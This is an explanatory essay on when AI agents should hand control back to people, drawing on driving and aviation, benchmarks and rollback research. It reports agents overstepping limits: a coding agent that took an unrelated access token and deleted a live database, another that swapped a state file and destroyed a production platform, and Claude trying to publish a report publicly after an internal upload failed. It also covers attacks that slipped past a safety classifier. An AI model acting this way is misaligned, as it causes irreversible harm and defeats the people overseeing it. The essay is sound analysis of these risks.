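But without the hint, the trained model made up a figure for its accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At a cost ratio of four, it then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to use an estimate of its accuracy but not to make one. The agent working on the invoicing code doesn't get this hint either.

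These were yes-or-no predictions, and better models have since replaced several of those tested. The formula doesn't depend on which model is used, but the measured thresholds and errors could be quite different for current models.

### Noticing that something is missing

Real tasks seldom come with a signal that a decision is due. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice for themselves that they need information. It used 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, with three to five gaps planted in each. The gaps were missing facts and ambiguous or contradictory instructions. In one query, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick".

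The agent could put questions to a simulated human, and it had to fill every gap to complete the task correctly. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
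| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

On database queries, the models succeeded 86–91% of the time with full information, but only 5–39% of the time when they had to decide whether to ask. This drop makes some models look worse at noticing gaps than they were. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps, but an agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in only about 14% of attempts, if the chances were independent. GPT-5.3-Codex did ask too little, finding only 14% of the gaps.

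Many of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the task description alone, without looking at the database, it found 11% of the gaps. A check before the job starts, like the one that allows a lane-keeping system to switch on, would have missed most of them.

Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop. Trinh and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. GPT models more often went ahead on a false assumption without any sign of doubt. An overseer who reads the reasoning might catch Claude's failure but would have little warning of the GPT models' failure.

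A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the human. It returned a stored answer if the question matched a gap in the task and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". It was never busy or misinformed, so real people would probably give slower and less useful answers. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions, but every task had gaps, so it can't show how often an agent would interrupt someone over a task with nothing missing.

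All four models in the table are now out of date. By December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These appear to be success rates across both types of task. GPT-5.4's leaderboard score is close to its average in the paper, but Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3%, against about 24% in the paper, so the testing may have changed. Even compared with 38.3%, the best score has doubled within a year.

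Judging when to ask still seems harder for agents than doing the work. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long software jobs, but scores only 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The two tests use different tasks and different software around the model, so we can't attribute the whole gap to poor judgment about when to ask.

Training can improve this judgment. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model found more gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software changes, and vice versa. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each type. Still, these results are better evidence that self-assessment improved than a model learning to do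 arithmetic with a hint.

### Updating the odds during the work

Because gaps appear during the work, an agent may need to keep revising its estimate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proposes a Bayesian method for this. The agent starts with an estimated chance of success and updates it with each new sign, such as how uncertain the model is about the next word. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the agent hands over to a stronger model, not to a person.

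The update is easiest to follow with odds:

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the sign in successful runs / its frequency in failed runs)

If the agent starts with a 60% chance of success, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A sign that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance. Another such sign lowers the chance to 27%. Developers have to learn these frequencies from past runs with known outcomes. The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, so if two come from the same confusion, counting both makes the estimate too extreme.

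In a simulation of 40,000 queries, this method gave 96.0% correct answers. A simpler rule, which handed over as soon as one sign crossed a fixed level, gave 91.0% with about the same amount of computing. But the simpler rule reached 95.6% with slightly more computing, so the method's advantage was fairly small, even though the simulation used the method's own assumptions.

Calibration mattered more than the choice of rule. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing queries produce the same signs as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries that the agent passed on fell from 47% to 37%. Similarly, the Tempe car's wrong predictions set off no alarm until it was too late.

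Shaikh also tested a fixed-threshold version on real models, in which a small coding model passed work to a larger one, and confirmed two of three predictions. This is a reasonable start, but it is little evidence about an agent that works for an hour and then hands over to a person.

### Triggers from outside the agent

Developers can also use separate software to determine when an agent must stop, so that less depends on the agent's own estimate. The simplest approach is a list of forbidden actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks any action that would send code or secrets to an outside destination. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own bans.

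A ban can be absolute even though recognising a violation takes judgment. The classifier has to determine whether an upload would expose something secret, so it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do, which didn't require assessing the report's quality.

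Such classifiers still miss things. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is the closest thing in agent work to a sensor-defined limit because counting blocks takes no judgment, although the classifier still uses judgment to decide what to block.

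In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar classifier in Cursor, another coding tool. It reviews only the actions that lists of allowed commands and a sandbox (a restricted environment) don't cover, and it can read the relevant files before deciding. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent gets an explanation and can often find a safer way to continue, so the user is interrupted in only about 7% of chats.

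Cursor's figure roughly suggests what Claude Code's two limits might detect. If a classifier blocked 4% of actions at random, the chance that three given consecutive actions were all blocked would be about one in 16,000, so a run of three probably means the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Twenty blocks would take about 500 reviewed actions, so a long session could reach that limit with nothing unusual going on.

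Once either limit is reached, safety again depends on the kind of manual approval that caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But someone whose agent has just had three actions blocked has a reason to look more closely.

Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly to look for verdicts that changed between runs, such as six approvals and four blocks for one action. A working seat-belt sensor, by contrast, gives the same reading every time if the belt stays buckled. Gomes and McPeak took the changing verdicts as a sign that the classifier's instructions were too vague.

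These triggers and an agent's own estimate cover different failures. An agent can get every due date wrong using only permitted commands, and a classifier that looks for danger wouldn't stop it. An agent can also be right about how to fix a fault and still try to delete something it wasn't authorised to touch. A better estimate of its accuracy wouldn't prevent that, so developers need both kinds of check.

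### What software can measure in an agent's work

The invoicing job contains some limits as firm as a car's and others that no software can check directly:

| Part of the job | What software can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether the agent opens the payments database | Misuse of data it may open |
| Irreversible actions | Whether a command deletes a table or sends an email | Whether the programmer wants this done |
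| Time and money | Minutes, tool calls and spending | Whether the agent is making progress |
| Getting stuck | Repeated errors or blocked actions | A wrong approach that runs smoothly |
| Working code | Whether the tests pass | Requirements that no test covers |
| Meaning of the request | Whether required details are present | Whether the agent has understood them |

Limits on access, spending and time are the most dependable, because software outside the agent can enforce them exactly. Most irreversible commands are also easy to recognise, although a script can hide one. Repeated errors and failed tests are useful warnings, but their absence doesn't mean the work is right, just as the Tempe car's clean fault log didn't mean it could handle the road. The agent has to rely largely on its own judgment to work out what the request means.

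Developers can sometimes turn a question of judgment into something measurable. The programmer could have the agent recreate 1,000 old invoices with the new code and stop if any due date differs from the original. This would catch the mix-up between calendar days and working days even if the agent suspected nothing. The check works because the old system already contains the right answers. If the programmer asked the agent to recommend new payment terms for customers, there would be no old answers to compare with.

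## What does a person inherit when an agent stops partway through?

An agent can be right to stop and still stop at a bad moment. If it was changing several records that must stay consistent, the person who takes over inherits a half-finished change as well as an unsolved problem.

Automation also tends to hand over control when the work is hard. The operators Bainbridge described had to step in after something had gone wrong, and the autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected because the speed readings had failed. Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

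People also seem to follow complex work less closely. When other companies' software used Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These are Claude's own estimates, and it tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The people who take over in the hardest handbacks may well be those who know least about what the agent has been doing.

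### A car can bring itself to a stop

If a driver ignores a takeover request, a car with conditional automation can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 157, as reproduced by the automotive information service MarkLines, says the system must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond appropriately. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments that took effect in January 2023 added provisions on these manoeuvres and lane changes.

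Stopping a car removes the danger from its motion but can create other dangers. In San Francisco, for example, stationary robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

An agent can stop more easily than a car because it only has to stop making tool calls. Whether stopping is safe depends on what it was doing. An agent that is only reading files can safely stop at any point, and one correcting thirty independent documents can stop after any of them. But if an agent has renamed a database column and hasn't yet updated the programs that use the old name, those programs will fail until somebody finishes the updates or changes the name back.

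An agent has an equivalent of the minimal risk manoeuvre only if it can reach a point where everything it has changed is consistent. Developers have to plan for this because a stuck agent may not be able to finish or undo a sequence of changes, and a crash or an expired login can stop it between any two steps.

### Four hundred refunds

In an invented example, a theatre cancels a performance and owes 400 customers £40 each. For each customer, an agent has to send the money through a payment provider, enter the refund in the theatre's ledger, and email a confirmation. Partway through, the provider starts rejecting the agent's requests, and the agent stops. It reports 230 payments, 210 ledger entries and 180 emails.

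The box office manager, who has to take over, will probably assume that the three groups fit inside one another:

| Customers | Has the money? | In the ledger? | Has the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 170 | No | No | No |

The totals don't prove this. With 400 customers, the 230 payments and 210 ledger entries could have as few as 40 customers in common (230 + 210 − 400). In that extreme case, 190 payments would be missing from the ledger, and 170 entries would record payments that never happened. An agent that worked through the list in order wouldn't produce a mismatch that large, but one that skipped some failed steps could produce a smaller one. So the manager needs to match order numbers rather than totals.

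Before doing anything else, the manager has to establish:

- which customers the payment provider, the ledger and the email system each show, because the agent's report may be wrong
- whether a 231st payment went through without the agent receiving confirmation
- whether any payments or emails are still waiting in a queue
- whether a colleague has refunded anyone since, for example a customer who phoned to complain
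- whether the list of customers and the amounts were right in the first place
- why the provider rejected the requests, since it may do so again

Some of this is in the agent's log, but the log can't show what colleagues did or what is still in a queue.

The manager can then finish the job, reverse it or reconcile the records. If the groups fit inside one another, finishing takes 170 payments, 190 ledger entries and 220 emails. This makes sense once the manager knows the list is right and the provider is working again. Reversing means recovering money from 230 people, correcting 210 entries and sending a second email to 180 customers. It makes sense only if the refunds were a mistake. Even then, it can't undo everything, because customers have read the first email and may have spent the money.

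Reconciling means making the records agree with what has already happened. It takes 20 ledger entries and 50 emails, and no money moves. Afterwards the theatre has dealt fully with 230 customers and hasn't started on the other 170. In effect, the manager carries out by hand the minimal risk manoeuvre that the agent didn't. Reconciling is probably the best first step, because the manager can then stop again safely and decide about the remaining customers without hurrying.

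Suppose the manager skips this and pays everyone who seems not to have had a refund. The cost depends on which record they trust:

| Record used to decide who still needs paying | Payments made | Customers paid twice | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | 170 | 0 | £0 |
| Ledger | 190 | 20 | £800 |
| Emails | 220 | 50 | £2,000 |
| None (start again) | 400 | 230 | £9,200 |

The ledger may be wrong, though people are likely to trust it because it is meant to record what the theatre has paid. Even the provider's record can mislead if it leaves out payments still in progress. The theatre may also be slow to discover an overpayment, since people who receive too much are less likely to complain than people who receive nothing.

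### When a confirmation goes missing

The doubtful 231st payment is an example of a lost acknowledgement, in which a server carries out a request but the confirmation never arrives. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with this. It ran 12 tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer, in pairs with the same random seed. In each pair, one run was normal and the other lost the confirmation.

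Agents completed 84% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When the software repeated any request that returned an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

The usual remedy is to make operations idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is naturally idempotent, but sending £40 is not. An idempotency key, a unique reference sent with the payment, can make it safe to repeat. If the server has already received that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again.

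With keys, the success rate rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. But across all 12 tasks, the share of trials with duplicates fell only from 53% to 45%, because most of the servers didn't check the keys. Keys on individual requests also failed when a fault occurred partway through a change with several parts, which is closer to the theatre's problem.

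The main experiment used two small open models, and the repeated requests came from a fixed rule in the surrounding software, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a leading agent would pay someone twice. But Sah and colleagues found that newer commercial models had the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault. The finding about keys should hold for any model, because a server that ignores the key can't detect a repeated request.

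### Checkpoints restore the agent, not the world

Many agents save checkpoints, copies of their progress that let them resume after a pause or crash. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back what an agent knows, but only partly what it has changed. If the theatre's agent restarts from a checkpoint saved after payment 200, it has no record of the 30 payments it made after that and may make them again.

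Developers can't assume that their software prevents this. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks and found that they differed in whether they reran finished work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run doesn't repeat completed work, but it did in the tests. LangGraph didn't repeat finished steps after a pause for human input, but it repeated some after a crash. A developer who moves an agent to another framework could start producing duplicates without seeing any error.

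A single approval can also cause an action to be carried out more than once. Khan had several processes pick up the same approval at once, and in 36 of 40 test configurations every process carried out the approved action. If the action were a payment, a manager who approved it once could cause it to be made ten times. Khan fixed this by having each process claim the approval in a shared record first, so that only one could go ahead. The tests used fixed scripts without a language model, which makes them easy to repeat, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

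Language models add another problem, because a restored agent may write the same request differently. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a transfer through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. After a restore, the agent made up a new reference, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment was small and used a single model, but the mechanism is simple. To prevent duplicate payments, ordinary software rather than the model should build the reference from details that don't change, such as the order number and the word "refund".

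### Transactions, and what they can't hold back

A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea to agents. The agent's work becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the software undoes the work's effects or compensates for them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this by delaying the consequences. The system makes local changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is done, it checks everything together and either releases it all or discards it. In 45 risky workflows, an ordinary agent let the harmful effect through every time. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped it in 14 cases, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The tests seem to have concentrated on the kind of multi-step failure that Cordon was built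 to catch, which makes the perfect score less surprising. Cordon also can't take back an email once it has released it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the bookings immediately, since it can cancel them later, but holds the email until all the bookings have succeeded. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the others and discards the email.

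In a test on customer-service tasks, with faults injected into tool calls at a rate of 30%, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57%). A simpler method that replayed from checkpoints finished 16 (53%), while six other methods managed between 0% and 7%. Atomix's advantage was clearer in a test of irreversible emails, where it blocked all 500 that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This depends on a developer having labelled each tool correctly.

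Neither system can make two outside organisations act at the same instant. Even if the theatre held all its refunds until the end, the payment provider could still start rejecting requests after the 230th. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limit, and their software reports such cases to a person.

The theatre could do more by having the agent pay one customer, enter the refund and send the email before starting on the next. If the agent stopped, the manager would then have at most one half-finished case to investigate instead of 50. This may be slower than handling payments in bulk, but the difference hardly matters for 400 refunds.

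### Undoing what has already happened

When an action has already taken effect, the software may be able to run a compensating action, which makes up for the first one without erasing it. For example, it might cancel a hotel room and pay the cancellation fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this to agents. SagaLLM has a language model write a compensating action for each step in advance, then runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its actions and has an undo agent reverse them. *POLAR* objects that people can check such a rollback only after it has run.

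Undoing an action also takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which destroys the information needed to restore it. So immediately before acting, its tools save whatever the undo will need. It can't undo payments and outside emails this way, so it marks them as unrecoverable and delays them until other agents have finished any earlier work that might affect them.

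*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever is acting can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. The theatre's emails fail the third condition. Its payments probably fail the second as well, because getting the money back may need the customer's help.

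Even a successful undo can erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else make a later change, and then restored the saved copy. This returned the file to exactly its state before the agent's edit, but erased the other person's change. Merging the versions kept both changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to sort out. If the theatre's bookkeeper has corrected an entry since the agent stopped, restoring last night's ledger would erase the correction, so the manager should reverse individual entries instead.

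Compensation can also fail partway through. When it does, the system in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) records the failure and alerts its operators, but doesn't try to reverse the partial compensation. The operators inherit a partial change that has been only partly undone, which is harder to deal with than what the theatre's manager inherits. Most research on agents that keep memory or other state over time offers no way to roll back at all. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 such works and found only 27 that did.

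A dry run is easier than any of this because it shows what would happen without doing it. For the theatre, it would list 400 names and a total of £16,000, which the manager could compare with the ticket sales. The manager could then spot a wrong list or amount, but couldn't have predicted from the dry run that the provider would start rejecting requests. The dry run can also go out of date if a colleague refunds someone before the real run begins.

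### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so many of them were presumably harmless.

A small share of calls can still affect a large share of tasks, because a task may involve many calls. If irreversible calls were spread at random, the chance that a task with n calls contained at least one would be:

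share of tasks affected = 1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ

That gives 8% of tasks with 10 calls, 33% with 50 and 55% with 100. But irreversible calls surely cluster, which lowers the share of tasks affected. An agent that sends newsletters makes many, and one that tidies code may make none. Anthropic couldn't link calls to tasks, so nobody can work out the true share from its data. Its sample also gives more weight to jobs with many calls, such as coding, than to short jobs like answering a customer.

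The 0.8% figure depends on Claude's judgment of what is irreversible, and people disagree about that as well. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools (21%) in their least recoverable class. That counts the tools available, not how often agents use them, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts, and most of the rest were more severe.

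Part of the difficulty is that the same command can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Deleting a file is reversible if a copy exists, for example. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode therefore now checks whether a project has unsaved work before judging a command that would discard that work.

### PocketOS: damage without a handback

A database deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 shows how much can depend on the route an agent takes. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident in a widely read post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

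Aquino's (2026) *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an IBM article based partly on an interview with Crane, dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the command. The volume held the live database. The whole thing took nine seconds, and Crane first realized something was wrong when he started getting texts about failing systems.

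The backups seemed to have been lost with the volume, and Crane wrote that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Railway later restored all the data.

Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains why the command was so destructive. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but a deletion through the API, the interface for other software, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same delay and postponed the deletion of backups.

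Crane complained that there was no confirmation step and nothing to keep the agent out of the live system. Abdelwahab adds that the token gave access to the entire account, and that narrower tokens existed but Railway's setup process made the broad one the easiest to create. A confirmation step might have helped, but only if someone read it, while the 48-hour delay would have helped even if no one was paying attention.

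The agent ran into a problem it could have asked about, but it acted without escalating. As a result, Crane inherited the damage instead of a decision to make.

### A run that stopped halfway

A case from two months earlier is closer to a true mid-task handback, although the person stopped the work, not the agent. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description and keeps a state file listing what it has already built.

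Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as if they weren't there and began to build everything again. He noticed a long list of new items, asked the agent why, and cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some of them.

Like the theatre's manager, he now had a partly finished job and needed to know which part was done. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform files across so that it could compare. He didn't notice that the agent had replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems of his online course platform.

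The agent then said it would be cleaner to let Terraform destroy what Terraform had created. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. With the old state file in place, the destroy command deleted the live platform, including a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

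The setup mistake on the new laptop, which Fortune (2026) described as the root cause, only created duplicates. The serious damage came during the clean-up, when Terraform used the wrong record to determine what to delete. The manager who pays refunds from the ledger makes the same kind of error.

Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent. He had also overruled its advice to keep the two projects separate, because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself. A preview of the last command would have listed the live database for deletion, and he had already shown he could spot a suspicious list.

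### Asking early or asking late

Both accidents might have gone differently if the agent had asked a question first. An agent that asks at the start interrupts before anything has gone wrong, but it may ask about the wrong things because it knows little about the job. If it waits, it can ask a better question, but there is less left for the answer to change.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how fast an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks, then supplied it after the agent had done 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The table shows how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, for missing goals (what to produce) and missing inputs (which data to use):

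| When the information arrived | Goal, tool-use tasks | Input, tool-use tasks | Goal, code repair | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

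On tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% didn't help. Delay did less harm on code repair, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its earlier code. Even the latest answers on code repair were better than never asking, so these results don't support, as a general rule, the claim in the paper's summary that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each figure is based on only about 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

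Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work that already depends on it)

Suppose the theatre's agent has sent 230 of the 400 refunds before it asks whether they should include the booking fee. The answer can affect only the remaining 170, so it is worth at most 42.5% of what it would have been worth at the start. Correcting the 230 already sent means a second round of payments, which could introduce new errors. Wrong steps in the benchmarks mostly wasted effort, so the results probably understate the harm of asking late when real money is moving.

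On their own, the models in the study asked questions late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three and may time their questions better.

For many jobs, it's better for an agent to do all the reversible work first and ask just before the first step that can't be undone. It can't ask everything at the start, because many gaps become apparent only during the work, as Trinh and colleagues found. The theatre's agent could read all 400 orders before paying anyone. Suppose it finds that 35 customers paid with gift vouchers. It couldn't have known to ask about them at the start, and if it had asked after 230 payments, about 20 of those customers would already have received cash.

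Some problems, such as expired cards, appear only once money moves. The agent could pay five customers first, check that the money, ledger entries and emails all agree, and raise any problem while there are only five cases to fix.

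## Which remedies from cars and cockpits suit AI agents?

Even a well-timed question does little good if the person who receives it is inattentive or out of practice. Some remedies from cars and cockpits keep people ready to take over, and others remove the need to take over.

The remedy with the most direct evidence for AI agents is an automated check that approves or blocks actions without asking anyone. But it screens for dangerous actions, so it can't replace a person who would notice work that is wrong but not dangerous. The evidence for practice, breaks and similar measures comes mostly from other kinds of work.

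### Sharing control or trading it

A takeover is abrupt because the driver gets all the control at once. Haptic shared control avoids this because the driver never stops steering. Motors gently push the steering wheel towards the path the automation has chosen, and the driver, whose hands stay on the wheel, can follow the push or resist it. This is meant to preserve situation awareness, since the driver feels every correction.

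De Winter and colleagues debated in front of their students for years whether shared control is better than traded control. Abbink, who argues for sharing, says traded control works in airliners because airlines select and train their pilots, put two in each cockpit, and usually give them more time than a driver has. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed control to the automation went off the road.

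De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that keeping a person involved also keeps human error. In one simulator study, shared control brought drivers only slightly closer to the middle of the lane (7.4 cm away on average instead of 8.7), and they drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. He also uses an experiment on swerving around a pedestrian to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the rest:

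| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Driver and automation, strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, weak guidance | 228 |

Sharing control did worse because the driver still had to steer correctly in time. De Winter calculates that automation alone would have the fewest collisions even if it were right only 75% of the time.

Petermeijer thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the environment. Trading suits simple, structured settings where the car can warn the driver well in advance and reach safety by itself, while sharing suits complex settings where the system's limits are unclear. He adds that a driver with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about something else. His proposal is a hypothesis, since few studies have compared the two directly.

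Petermeijer's conditions usually occur together on the road, but not with agents. An agent's limits are unclear, which favours sharing control, but it can usually wait for an answer, which favours trading control. Text also can't work like the push on the wheel, because people have to read it.

Dividing the thinking is probably the closest thing to shared control. The programmer would decide how to restructure the invoicing code and work through the hard parts, while the agent does the rest. Endsley and Kiris found that people who kept more control over decisions lost less awareness. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the few programmers who had AI write code and then worked to understand it did best on the quiz. Both results are encouraging, but nobody in either study took over from an agent.

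### Practice by hand

Manual practice is a remedy for fading skill. De Winter and colleagues report that in 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, occasionally for whole departures and arrivals. This advice was not binding, but US rules do require airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days and to train in a simulator in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the Air France 447 accident.

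There is good evidence that people can recover a manual skill quickly. In a 1958 experiment, people learned to keep a model aircraft pointing at a target, then stopped for one or two years. They were worse when they returned, but regained their earlier level in about 15 minutes. The evidence that automation itself erodes pilots' skill is weaker. In one simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft.

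Hand-flying also exercises the skill that pilots seem to keep best. An agent's overseer is more likely to need to diagnose a problem, so the equivalent practice would be tracking down a real fault without the agent every week or two. This probably helps, as practice does elsewhere, but it is unclear how much an overseer needs.

If the agent has paused, a programmer, unlike a driver, can spend an hour getting back into practice before touching the code. However, recovering the ability to trace a difficult fault may take far longer than recovering the ability to steer a model aircraft.

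### Warnings, read-back and cross-checks

Staged warnings, like the increasingly insistent takeover requests that UN Regulation No. 157 requires, are meant for people who have looked away. De Winter and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off. A car that warns more readily gives the driver more time but raises more false alarms, and drivers who get too many may stop trusting the system or switch it off.

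Louder alerts would do little for someone already looking at a permission prompt. They might help someone who is running several agents and has missed a request, though Long and colleagues' dashboard suggests that noticing a request is the easier part of handling it.

For permission prompts, basing the stages on possible harm would make more sense. A request to delete a database would then look very different from a request to list some files. Hossain and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports this, since people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the consequences and the full log.

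Airline crews also use procedures to catch misunderstandings. A pilot reads an air traffic controller's instruction back so that the controller can correct any mistake, and the two pilots check each other's actions. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* why airlines make checking an explicit duty. When all is going well, usually nobody notices a missed check, whereas putting off other work has immediate consequences.

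One study simulated a day of drone deliveries, with 60 flights and one failing battery that somebody had to notice. No monitoring method was perfect. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked. When the workload rose, checks came too late or not at all. The workers were computer models, so boredom can't explain the failures. Requiring someone to check is therefore not enough if that person lacks the time or the information.

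Read-back needs some changes to work with an agent. If the programmer says that payment is due after 30 days and the agent repeats the sentence, neither will discover that one means working days and the other calendar days. If the agent instead gives an example, such as an invoice dated 1 March being due on 31 March, the programmer can see that it has assumed calendar days.

A second reviewer might help less than one would hope. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%:

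1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.25

Two people reviewing the same command probably wouldn't make independent mistakes, because a command that looks harmless to one person tends to look harmless to another. Each might also rely on the other to read it.

### Limits on duty time

US rules limit a two-pilot airline crew to eight or nine hours of flying, depending on when they start work. The rules are meant to prevent fatigue, which builds up over the day and with lost sleep. But visual attention can decline within half an hour, as Bainbridge noted, so a person could obey a nine-hour limit and still be inattentive for most of the shift.

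People overseeing agents would need to work in much shorter stretches between breaks, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start. Even if breaks restored people completely, which is optimistic, the testers would again catch only about 17% of dangerous commands.

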